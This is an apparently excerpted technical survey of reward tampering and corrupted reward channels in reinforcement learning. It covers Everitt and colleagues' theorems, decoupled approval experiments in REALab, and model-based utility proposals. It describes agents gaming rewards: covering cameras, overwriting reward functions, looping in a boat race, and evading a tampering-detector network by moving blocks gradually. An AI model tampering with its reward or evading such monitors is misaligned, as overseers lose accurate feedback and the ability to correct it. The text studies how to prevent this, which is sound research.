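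A large enough penalty for using the reset solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, the agents learned the task in 3 of 20 runs, and with 0.1 they learned it in all 20. Metoyer had predicted that they would keep tampering at 0.1. This is the trainer's strategy of punishing interference. Conditions favoured it here, because the reset could change the agent's needs but not the penalty. With a full delusion box, the agents could have removed the penalty as well.

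## What can be learned from rewards that may be false

A reward-maximiser with a delusion box prefers the false reward even when it knows that the reward is false. A designer might therefore build an agent that wants the true reward and treats the reward it receives only as evidence of the true one. This agent would gain nothing by inflating the reward it receives, but it would have to work out which rewards to believe. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that rewards alone are not enough to work this out, even in an otherwise easy world, and identifies a kind of feedback that can be enough.

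### Corrupt reward Markov decision processes

One of their examples is a household robot that finds that its reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives it the maximum reward. To model such cases, Everitt and colleagues start from an ordinary Markov decision process, with finitely many states and actions and with rewards between 0 and 1, and add two functions. The true reward function $\dot R$ gives the reward that the designer would want each state to have. The corruption function $C$ turns this into the reward that the agent observes:

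$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

The corruption function leaves rewards unchanged in the kitchen, so the robot observes a true reward of 0.6 as 0.6, but in the shower it turns every true reward into 1. Adding a corruption function to a Markov decision process gives a corrupt reward Markov decision process, or CRMDP. The agent sees its state and the observed reward, but it never sees the true reward or knows the corruption function.

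The boat that went round in circles also fits this model, since its score was too high in the states that made up the loop. A wireheading agent fits too, if the model's states include some where the agent has taken over the reward channel. But in the model, the agent always knows which state it is in, and a given state always corrupts rewards in the same way. The model therefore doesn't cover a delusion box that replaces the agent's observations.

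Corruption of this sort is harder to handle than noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses a grader that inverts its scores for a whole group of answers with probability $p$. On average, this multiplies the learning signal by $1-2p$, so with $p = 0.2$ the signal shrinks to 60% of its size but still points in the right direction. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary replace some of the reward samples with any value. The rest are genuine, so an agent that keeps returning to a state will collect genuine samples there. In the shower every sample is false, and the robot receives the same reward of 1 however often it returns.

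Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an optimal policy that knows the true environment. If $\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$ is the expected total of true rewards that policy $\pi$ collects in world $\mu$ over $t$ steps, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t) = \max_{\pi'}\dot G_t(\mu,\pi') - \dot G_t(\mu,\pi).$$

If the shower is really worth 0 and the best room is worth 0.9, a robot that showers forever has a regret of 0.9 per step. The agent does not know which world it is in, so the theorems concern its worst-case regret, the largest regret it has in any world of its environment class.

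### The mirror argument

If the agent cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation.

The proof pairs each world $\mu$ with a mirror world $\mu^-$. Both have the same states, and actions have the same effects in both, but in the mirror world

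$$\dot R^-(s) = 1-\dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x).$$

Good states have become bad and bad ones good, and the new corruption function undoes the change before the agent can see it:

$$C^-_s\big(\dot R^-(s)\big) = C_s\big(1-(1-\dot R(s))\big) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

The agent receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in $\mu$, it collects $t-G$ in the mirror world.

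Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy could collect in $\mu$. The agent's regret in $\mu$ is $M-G$. In the mirror world the best possible total is $t-m$, so the agent's regret there is $(t-m)-(t-G) = G-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$ whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more. To complete the proof, we take $\mu$ to be the world in which $M-m$, the regret of the worst possible policy, is largest.

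A robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes in the kitchen. Both rewards may be true, or they may be inverted, so that the shower is really worth 0 and the cakes are worth 1. If the robot spends a fraction $x$ of its time in the shower, it loses an average of $1-x$ per step in the first case and $x$ in the second. It minimizes its worst-case loss by splitting its time equally, which loses 1/2 per step in either case.

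With more states, the worst-case regret is higher than the theorem's factor of one half suggests. Suppose the agent can go straight to any of $n$ states, all of which give the same observed reward. There must be at least one state where it spends, on average, at most $1/n$ of its time. If that state has a true reward of 1 and the others have 0, the agent's regret is at least $1-1/n$ per step. An agent that picks states at random has exactly this regret in the worst case. This is consistent with the conclusion of Everitt and colleagues that no agent can outperform a random one without some assumption about the corruption.

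A Bayesian agent would still have a belief about the shower, but that belief would come entirely from its prior. Bayes' rule changes the relative weight of two hypotheses only when they give the data different probabilities, and a world and its mirror always give the data the same probability. If the agent starts out 1,000 times as confident in one as in the other, it will still be exactly 1,000 times as confident after a million steps. The theorem therefore shows that learning the true reward requires further assumptions. As Everitt and colleagues say, this result is not surprising, because a class that allows every corruption function leaves no connection between observed and true reward.

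### A few corrupt states in an easy world

Two kinds of assumption might help. The first limits how much corruption there can be. For example, the designers may know that some states are safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory, and that at most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also considered assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true one, but this is false in all their examples. The shower, for instance, gives a reward of 1 for something that may be worth nothing.

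The other kind of assumption makes the world easy for the agent. It can get from any state to any other, and it can stay in any state. Good states are also plentiful, in the sense that for every number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$. At least half of the risky states therefore have a true reward of at least 0.5. This excludes worlds in which the only valuable state is one the agent cannot recognise.

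Everitt and colleagues then compare two Bayesian agents. The RL agent maximises expected observed reward, while the CR ("corrupt reward") agent maximises expected true reward and uses observed rewards only to update its beliefs. If the CR agent concludes that the shower's reward is probably corrupt, it stays out of the shower.

It need not. For any number $n$ of risky states, as long as at least two may be corrupt, Everitt and colleagues construct a class of worlds that meets all these assumptions and in which both agents have a worst-case regret of

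$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

per step in the long run. With six risky states that is 5/6. The construction is easy to follow in that case. The agent can move to any state at will, and it has visited them all.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward if no state is corrupt | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward if states 1 and 6 are corrupt | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

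The RL agent goes to state 6 and stays there. If states 1 and 6 are corrupt, it gets 1/6 per step when it could have had 1 in state 1, so it loses 5/6 per step. The CR agent observes the same rewards whether or not those states are corrupt. If its prior favours the hypothesis that the rewards are true, it also settles in state 6 and loses just as much.

A more suspicious prior does not help, because whichever state the agent prefers, the class contains a world with the same observed rewards in which that state is nearly worthless. If the CR agent distrusts very high rewards and prefers state 4, it does badly in the world where state 4 is worth only 1/6, state 1 is worth 1, and the other observed rewards are true. If it is so suspicious that it prefers state 1, which has the lowest observed reward, it does badly in the world where no rewards are corrupt.

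For the CR agent, the theorem requires a prior under which, in at least one world in the class, one state has a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others once the agent has visited every state. Nearly all priors meet this condition. The exceptions are some highly uniform priors, which leave the agent with a tie and have a total volume of zero in the space of possible priors.

How much this result should worry a designer depends on whether the worst case is the right one to consider. Suppose that only the two hypotheses in the table are possible and that the agent correctly gives the corrupt one a probability of 1%. The agent then loses an average of about 0.008 per step by settling in state 6, and no other policy does better on average. The argument for considering the worst case is that an agent is more likely to choose a state when an error raises its reward. This is why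 the agents in the shower and the boat race preferred the corrupt states. The argument is strong against the RL agent but weaker against a CR agent whose prior already accounts for such errors. However, someone has to supply that prior, and the agent's experience will not correct it.

Everitt and colleagues propose two remedies for corrupted rewards. An agent can choose at random among many states with high observed rewards (quantilisation), which limits the harm from a few corrupt states, or it can get better data.

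### Decoupled feedback

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If the shower short-circuits the robot's reward sensor, the robot's only evidence about the reward of being in the shower comes from that sensor. Decoupled feedback is evidence about the reward of states other than the one the agent is in. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask someone whether it should be in the shower.

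In the formal version, an agent in state $s$ receives a pair $\langle s', \hat R_s(s')\rangle$, where $s'$ is a randomly chosen state and $\hat R_s(s')$ is its reward as it appears from $s$. The second entry may be blank if the agent cannot learn about $s'$ from $s$. A state from which the agent can get feedback about $s'$ is called an observer of $s'$. Everitt and colleagues again assume that some states may be safe and at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. A corrupt state may now give false feedback about any state, but feedback from every other state is either true or blank.

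Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. A standard agent observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The true rewards could be (0, 1) if neither state is corrupt, (1, 1) if state 1 is corrupt, or (0, 0) if state 2 is. The agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both to be corrupt. An agent with decoupled feedback receives information about both states in each state. If it receives (0, 1) in both, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other rewards would mean that both states had given false feedback.

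This agent was fortunate that the two observers agreed. If it had received (0, 1) in state 1 and (1, 1) in state 2, it would know that one of them was corrupt but not which, and the reward of state 1 would remain unsettled. A third observer would break the tie. The general theorem requires enough observers for this to work in every case. The agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if each state has either

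- at least one safe observer, or
- more than $2q$ observers.

An agent can believe a safe observer. If at most $q$ observers are wrong, the agent can also find the right answer by majority vote among at least $2q+1$ observers, because at least $q+1$ of them are right and all give the same answer. For example, if three states may be corrupt, seven observers are enough.

The proof uses an agent that moves at random until it has received feedback about every state from every one of its observers. The expected time this takes is at most $4D|\mathcal A|^{2D}|\mathcal S|^3$ steps, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, and $D$ is the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart. With 25 states, four actions and $D = 5$, the bound is about 330 billion steps. An agent that explored deliberately should need far fewer, but the theorem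 guarantees only that the time is finite.

Under the same conditions, the CR agent's regret per step shrinks to zero. Everitt and colleagues prove this by comparing the CR agent with one that combines the wandering agent and a standard algorithm that learns to act well once it knows the reward function. The combined agent's total regret grows more slowly than $t$ in every world of the class. The CR agent has the lowest possible expected regret under its prior, so its expected regret can't be higher than the combined agent's. But if its regret kept growing in proportion to $t$ in some world, its expected regret would eventually be higher, even after weighting by that world's prior probability. The proof depends on realisability, because a world outside the class has no prior weight.

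Everitt and colleagues applied the condition to four ways of learning what is valuable.

| Source of feedback | Observers of a given state | Is the condition realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | Only the state itself | Only if there is no corruption |
| Actions of a human who knows the true reward | States from which the human could soon reach it | Often not |
| Stories about what people value | Any state in which the agent can hear a story | Yes, through many observers |
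| Occasional careful evaluations by a supervisor | Any state in which the agent can consult the supervisor, including the laboratory | Yes, through a safe observer |

They recommend combining sources and note that people do the same. A child learns from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories, and from what its parents tell it about situations it is not in.

### When observers share an error

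The theorem is stated in terms of the number of corrupt observers, so it suits errors that depend on where the agent is, such as a short-circuit in the shower that does not affect what the robot hears in the kitchen. It is much less suited to errors about the thing being judged. If the robot's owner wrongly believes that a cleaning product is harmless, the robot will get the same false answer in every room. Every state is then corrupt, and more rooms add no information. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human irrationality and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. They also point out that the no-free-lunch theorem still applies to decoupled feedback in general, because an agent cannot distinguish a world without corruption from one in which all states are consistently corrupt.

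Language models that grade text can make errors on the same items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared the answers of 32 models with human labels on three tests of everyday inference from text. All 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one test, 8 in another and 4 in the third. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been far below one. A majority vote beat the best single model on only one of the three tests. These figures do not prove that the models share a particular flaw, because errors would also cluster if some items were harder than others. Whatever the cause, no vote among the models could have found the right answer on an item where all 32 disagreed with a correct human label.

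*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model used as a judge overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that looking for contradictions does not reveal errors that are shared and consistent with one another.

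The agent also needs to know $q$, or which states are safe, and it cannot learn either from the feedback alone. If it assumes that at most three states are corrupt and there are really four, those four can form a majority of seven observers and all report the same false reward. Everitt and colleagues also leave open what happens if the agent can change the corruption function, if it may be mistaken about its own state, or if there are infinitely many states.

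A missing reward is easier to deal with than a false one, because the agent knows when a reward is missing but has no such warning when it is false. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies agents whose reward is sometimes hidden, as when a human supervisor leaves the room. The supervisor's absence doesn't change the task or the rewards the supervisor would give if present. Some rewards may stay hidden forever, and the agent then assumes the worst about the actions that lead to them.

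Finally, cross-checking helps only if the agent's objective favors learning the true reward. Everitt and Hutter note that an agent that overrides its reward signal also overrides any penalty for tampering.

### A human whose actions the agent misreads

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and an agent both try to maximise the same reward function, but only the human knows it, so the agent infers it from the human's actions. Everitt and colleagues describe a disagreement among safety researchers about whether corrupt evidence could mislead such an agent. Some thought it could not, since the agent uses its data only as evidence and has no incentive to corrupt it. Others thought the agent was as vulnerable as any reinforcement learner, since the human's action is just another signal that depends on the reward function. The theorem on decoupled feedback suggests that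 the answer depends on how many states provide evidence, and Everitt and colleagues built a counterexample in which too few do.

It has two states, which one can picture as a kitchen and a steamy bathroom. The agent can go to either at will, or it can wait. If it waits in the kitchen, it stays there whatever the human does. If it waits in the bathroom, the human's action affects where it ends up. Everitt and colleagues give the probabilities in terms of an unknown number $p$ between 0 and 0.5:

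| Human's action in the bathroom | Chance of moving to the kitchen | Chance of staying in the bathroom |
|---|---|---|
| "Kitchen" | $1-p$ | $p$ |
| "Bathroom" | $0.5-p$ | $0.5+p$ |

Whenever the agent waits in the bathroom, it sees the human choose "bathroom", but half the time it ends up in the kitchen. It has two hypotheses. Under the first, $p = 0$, the agent perceives the action correctly, and the human prefers the bathroom. Under the second, $p = 0.5$, the human prefers the kitchen and always chooses "kitchen", but the steam makes the agent misread the action. Both hypotheses predict what the agent sees, including a move to the kitchen exactly half the time, so waiting longer cannot tell the agent which is true. If the agent considers correct perception more likely, it stays in the bathroom forever, and its regret is as large as possible if the human prefers the kitchen.

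The counterexample refutes the claim that an agent is safe as long as it treats its data as evidence. All the information about the human's preference comes from the bathroom, the one state that may be corrupt. But the example depends on the coincidence that both preferences lead to the kitchen equally often. A human who wants the kitchen succeeds with probability $1-p$, which is never below 0.5, and one who wants the bathroom ends up in the kitchen with probability $0.5-p$, which is never above 0.5. These probabilities are equal only when $p$ is 0.5 for the first human and 0 for the second. For any other pair of values, the agent could learn the human's preference from how often it ends up in the kitchen, without seeing the human's action. Everitt and colleagues remark that fooling this agent took a much more elaborate construction than fooling a standard reinforcement learner, so it may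 be less vulnerable.

### Early experiments with feedback the agent could move

In 2020, researchers at DeepMind tested a form of decoupled feedback on neural networks. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world with no protected reward channel. All feedback to the agent passes through "registers", pairs of blocks lying on the floor, and the distance between the two blocks is the number the agent receives. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block of a pair corrupts the feedback for a single step, while moving the other corrupts it from then on.

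The accompanying model extends the CRMDP by letting the agent ask questions. At each step, the agent takes an action and submits a query, such as "how good would it be to turn left?". A supervisor answers truthfully, but the environment may corrupt the answer before it reaches the agent.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a learning algorithm based on this. The supervisor's feedback is approval, a score for how good an action is, taking into account its long-term consequences. The agent therefore tries to choose the action with the highest approval and does not plan ahead. In each state it draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

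Suppose the agent can work, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. It starts by doing each half the time. If it gets feedback on the action it has just taken, it receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If the action it asks about is instead drawn independently of the action it takes, a query about working returns 1 when the agent worked and 11 when it tampered, for an average of 6. A query about tampering returns 0 or 10, for an average of 5. Working therefore averages 1 more than tampering, which matches the true difference in approval.

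Uesato and colleagues proved this for any corruption that adds the same amount to every answer in a given state. A policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts a policy in proportion to the feedback, moves on average in the direction

$$\mathbb E\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big],$$

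where $k$ is the query, $\delta$ is the true approval and $c_{s'}$ is the amount that the next state adds. The last term splits into two factors because the query is independent of the action taken, and its second factor is always zero. The corruption therefore has no effect on the average update. Unlike the theorem with $2q$ observers, this result allows every state to be corrupt, but it restricts the form of the corruption.

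In the main experiment, the agent collected small apples worth 1 each and could then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the agent ever received feedback that was wrong by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
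| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Standard, with a protected reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent ignored the apples and carried the blocks about. The penalty relied on a neural network trained to recognise tampering, which flagged 98% of a separate tampering agent's episodes. The agent trained with this penalty evaded the network by moving each block a little at a time. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions mostly gathered apples, but threw a block if they passed one. Decoupling removed most of this remaining tampering, lowering the rate to 6%, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

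Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning thus came from approval, and a smaller part came from decoupling. Approval gave the agents a lot of help, because it came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. In effect, the agents had a supervisor who knew the solution. Most results are averages of only two training runs.

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real situations. It fails for an action that raises only the feedback about itself, such as persuading the supervisor that persuasion is good. In the example above, suppose that tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering. An agent that tampers half the time would then see an average of 5 for tampering and 1 for working, so it would learn to tamper. If it tampered only 5% of the time, the average for tampering would be 0.5, so it would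 learn to work. This fits their suggestion that the method may still work if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such an action at each step, though they left a proof to future work.

### Language models and a verified record

Decoupled feedback gives an ideal Bayesian agent what it needs to diagnose a corrupt channel. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested whether language models draw the right conclusion from it. The models read the history of a game with two options, one of which gives a point each round. A reporter announces the result of each choice. After the fourth round, the options may swap values, the reporter may start announcing the opposite of every result, or both or neither may happen. As in the mirror argument, a swap with an honest reporter produces exactly the same history as no swap with a lying reporter.

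Nik Khah then added a verified record, one line showing a later round's actual result next to the reporter's claim about it. Under the rules, a reporter who starts lying lies in every later round, so this line is enough to tell whether the reporter was honest. It acts as a single safe observer. The models had to judge the reporter's honesty by choosing one of two letters, without writing out any reasoning.

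| Model | Lying reporter caught | Honest reporter cleared, no swap | Honest reporter cleared, after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93–94% | 84% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 62% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | over 99% | 74% | 52% |

The models almost always identified a lying reporter, but they often accused an honest one whose claim the record had just confirmed. Nik Khah had predicted that the 72B model would wrongly accuse the reporter in 35% of cases after a swap, but it did so in 58%.

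Some of these errors may come from misreading the prompt. Even when the prompt stated what had happened, the 72B model got 11% of the honest cases after a swap wrong, and Llama got 26% wrong. The firmest result is that, when nothing had changed, the 72B model was right every time the prompt contained the answer but accused the honest reporter 38% of the time when it had to infer the answer from the record. Irrelevant details also affected the verdicts on honest reporters, though they hardly changed the verdicts on liars. With honest reporters, the Qwen models did much worse if the record concerned the sixth round instead of the fifth, and Llama did worse if the letter for "honest" came later in the alphabetical pool.

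The models came out in 2024, and Nik Khah deliberately did not let them reason before answering, so newer models that reason first may do much better. The test was also easier than a real diagnosis would be. No number of verified records would expose a reporter that lied only in rounds nobody checked.

Nik Khah also asked the models, in a separate prompt, which of two new options was the winning one. Only the reporter had given any information about these options, so a model that had identified the reporter as a liar should have picked the one reported as losing. Even on histories where they had correctly identified the liar, the Qwen models picked the right option only 12% to 20% of the time and Llama 37% to 44%, so they mostly picked the option reported as winning.

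## A reward function written in advance

Decoupled feedback helps only if someone provides it while the agent is running. In the preprogrammed setup, nobody does, because the designers fix the reward function before launch. Many practical applications of reinforcement learning use this setup, and their designers often arrive at the function through much trial and error.

Everitt and Hutter expect a reward function written in advance to differ from what its designers want, even if the agent never tampers with anything. People do not fully know what they want. They also cannot express everything they do know in a program, because time and computing power are limited and programs have bugs.

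### Failures on the way from the world to the reward

The earliest failures concern observations. A vacuum-cleaning robot can avoid seeing dirt by looking away or covering its lens. Everitt and Hutter also imagine a subtler case, inspired by altered stop signs that researchers designed to fool self-driving cars. A factory robot puts up coloured tape in a pattern that makes its reward function classify an unfinished job as finished, even though the camera works and the image is accurate. A human supervisor could notice the tape and withhold the reward, but a preprogrammed function will reward the same trick every time.

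A reward function can be misspecified, as in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers assumed that a high score would go with a good race. That may hold for players trying to win, but it did not hold for an agent rewarded for its score. Suppose that finishing the race earns 100 points and ends the game, while driving in circles earns 1 point every two steps. Finishing is then better in a game of fewer than 200 steps, and circling is better in a longer one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The agent does exactly what the function rewards, and no sensor, program or signal has changed.

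Even a good reward function may change after launch, either through deliberate tampering or by accident. For example, an AI system that is improving its own program could introduce a subtle error into its reward function.

The last weak point is the reward signal. A bug in some versions of the game Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Everitt and colleagues point out that a capable agent could use such a bug to set its score directly.

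### Scoring plans with the current function

An agent that maximises the sum of its future reward signals can gain from interfering at any of these points. Its utility function is

$$u^{\mathrm{RL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_k.$$

Everitt and Hutter recommend a different objective, simulation optimisation. The agent predicts what it would do and observe under each plan, and scores the prediction with the reward function it has now:

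$$u^{\mathrm{SO}}_t = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k \tilde R_t(a_{1:k},o_{1:k}).$$

Here $k$ runs over all time steps, but $t$ stays fixed at the moment of planning. The formula contains no future reward functions or reward signals, so changing them cannot raise the score. The agent cannot change $\tilde R_t$ either, because its next action can affect only later versions of the function. But the formula does contain the predicted observations, which the agent can influence.

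A cleaning robot that plans ten steps ahead illustrates the difference. Its reward function returns the share of the camera image that shows no dirt. The room is half clean, so the reward is currently 0.5. The robot has three plans to choose from:

- It can clean. The image stays half clean for four steps and is 90% clean after that.
- It can spend one step driving to its docking station and then overwrite its reward function with one that always returns 1.
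- It can spend two steps fetching a cloth and then cover the camera, so that the image is black and shows no dirt.

Without discounting, cleaning brings $4 \times 0.5 + 6 \times 0.9 = 7.4$ under either objective. Overwriting the function brings $0.5 + 9 \times 1 = 9.5$ in reward signals, but only $10 \times 0.5 = 5$ if the robot applies its current function to the images it would see, which still show a half-dirty room. Covering the camera brings $2 \times 0.5 + 8 \times 1 = 9$ under both objectives.

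| Plan | Sum of reward signals | Score from the current function | Actual cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Overwrite the reward function | **9.5** | 5 | 5 |
| Cover the camera | 9 | **9** | 5 |

The signal-maximiser overwrites its reward function. The simulation optimiser gains nothing from that, so it covers the camera instead, and the owner's room stays dirty in both cases. Simulation optimisation alone also doesn't give the robot a reason to protect its reward function from others. Whether it has such a reason depends on whether it takes into account that its own program may change.

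Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to use the idea, before it had its current name, in his design for Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, call it an elegant solution and note that it is easiest to implement when the agent knows its reward function. The agent also needs an explicit model, since it has to predict observations separately from rewards. Everitt and Hutter left open how a model-free algorithm could do the same.

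### Why a written penalty may not bind

Everitt and Hutter support the comparison with two theorems. One is that, for signal-maximisers, any history in which every reward is 1 is optimal, whatever combination of corruptions produced it. Rewards cannot exceed 1, so no other history can have a larger sum.

This limits what designers can achieve by writing a penalty for tampering into the reward function. Suppose they make the robot's function return 0 from the moment the robot overwrites the function or covers the camera. Covering the camera now brings only $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, so neither agent does it. But overwriting still brings the signal-maximiser 9.5, because the new function does not include the penalty. The penalty doesn't even apply to the step in which the robot overwrites the function, since in Everitt and Hutter's equations the altered function already scores that step. The designers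 could also withhold the reward for driving to the docking station, but that would remove only 0.5, and overwriting would still bring 9, compared with 7.4 for cleaning.

The same penalty works on the simulation optimiser. It scores the overwriting plan with the current reward function, which now gives a total of 0.5, so cleaning is its best plan. More generally, the theorem on simulation optimisers shows that a history in which every reward is 1 is optimal only if the current function would also give 1 at every step. An optimal history of this kind therefore cannot contain any type of corruption for which the current function gives a lower value. The robot's original function used images but not actions, so it was unlikely to distinguish a covered camera from a clean room.

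Both theorems concern perfect scores. They do not establish how likely an agent is to find a way of getting one, or what a simulation optimiser will do if it cannot, for example because the room never gets more than 90% clean. The larger practical difficulty is designing the penalty. Everitt and Hutter think it is probably hard to write a reward function that punishes every kind of corruption. For example, a rule against covering the lens would not stop the agent from switching off the lights. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a forum post, makes the same objection to utility functions that penalise wireheading, arguing that the rule would have to be perfect because the agent would exploit any flaw in it.

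### Utility from observations or from a model

Daniel Dewey proposed observation-utility agents in 2011. Such an agent has a utility function over its whole history of actions and observations, and it chooses actions by applying this function to the histories it predicts. In effect, it is a simulation optimiser whose function depends on the history.

In principle, a function of this type can rule out every trick. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, there is a function that gives reward only as long as the history matches that policy. But a designer who knew the policy could program it directly. Designers want a function that recognises a clean room and leaves the agent to find a good way of cleaning it. Such a function is difficult to write if its only input is images and the robot can influence them.

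Everitt and colleagues explain why the camera is harder to protect than the reward function. A reward function is a program, so the robot can run the current version on any input it imagines. To do the same with the camera, the robot would have to work out what today's uncovered camera would show in an imagined room, which requires a representation of the room as well as of the images.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility from such a representation. The agent first infers the most probable model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$. The model has internal variables $z$, such as the amount of dirt on the floor, whose values the agent may not observe directly. The agent's utility is an average over the values they might have:

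$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

If the cleaning robot computed its utility from the floor variable, covering the camera would score 5 instead of 9, because its model predicts that the floor would stay half dirty. The robot would therefore clean the floor instead. The forum post suggests a similar change to AIXI, giving it a utility function that depends on the agent's actions and the program the world runs on.

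Hibbard demonstrated the idea with two small examples in which the agent has a delusion box. In one, the environment randomly sets a variable $s$ to true or false every four steps. The agent receives a utility of 1 for each correct prediction of $s$. If it watches $s$, it is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, for an average of $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. If it uses the box to overwrite its observations, it always has to guess and averages 0.5, so it chooses to watch $s$ instead. The agent can also discover that $s$ is distinct from its observation of $s$. When it briefly turns the box on and then off, the observation returns to its earlier value, so something other than the observation must have stored that value.

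These examples favour the proposal, because the agent cannot affect the variable and gets utility only for predicting it. Hibbard acknowledges he has no general proof. He also notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment would no longer need to observe it. Such an agent would gain nothing from the box but would have no reason to avoid it.

A more general argument applies to agents that, like the cleaning robot, want to change a variable. A Bayesian agent's current estimate is the average of the estimates it might have later, weighted by their probabilities. The robot therefore cannot expect to raise its estimate of the floor's cleanliness merely by choosing what to look at. This assumes the robot's model correctly describes what a cloth does to a camera.

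### Finding the right variable

The proposal works only if the utility function refers to the right variable. The designers write the function before the agent has learned its model, so they cannot specify a variable in that model directly. They must instead supply a description, perhaps with pictures, which the agent must match to something in the model it learns. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this matching exist. He accepts that the approach cannot work in every environment, because a description may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. But he expects people who build agents for the physical world to know enough about it to write usable descriptions.

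Matching a description to the wrong variable could be worse than finding no match. In the example, the utility function refers to "the environment variable that is observed", which Hibbard takes to be $s$. If the agent matched this description to its own observation instead, it would use the delusion box to set the observation to whatever it had predicted, and would receive 1 at every step instead of 0.875. Hibbard's wording excludes this match because the observation is not an environment variable, but a learned model may not label its variables this way. As long as nobody covers the camera, the dirt on the floor and the dirt in the image may agree almost perfectly, so a description could easily be matched to the wrong one.

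Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, agrees that his agents need an accurate model, but replies that an inaccurate one causes simpler and more serious failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves trying to dry their hair. This is a fair reply to the objection that the model may be wrong, but it does not help identify the variable, because which of the two the designers meant, the floor or the image, cannot be determined from a model that predicts both perfectly.

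Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about rewards based on an agent's beliefs. Such rewards solve the problem of corrupted observations only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly, and a change to the model can make it misinterpret them. One model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes these numbers as input would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. The agent's observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, whether it has done its task.

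Everitt and colleagues add that a belief cannot contain more information than the history it summarises. Dewey's approach can therefore reward anything that Hibbard's can. The advantage of Hibbard's approach is that a clean floor may be easier to describe than the histories of images and actions that lead to one. Designers must then interpret the agent's model instead of its camera images. This seems worthwhile if the agent has no reason to tamper with its model, because its beliefs then relate to the world in a stable enough way for people to learn to interpret them.

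### Action-observation grounding

A very capable robot might do more than cover its camera. It could build itself a second camera and a second set of controls, use them to act freely, and show pictures of a spotless room to the original camera.

Everitt and Hutter argue that the ideal agents in their theory would not consider this plan, because of a property they call action-observation grounding. These agents search only over policies, which choose among the original actions based on the original history. Their options therefore exclude any plan that uses information from another camera or sends commands through other controls.

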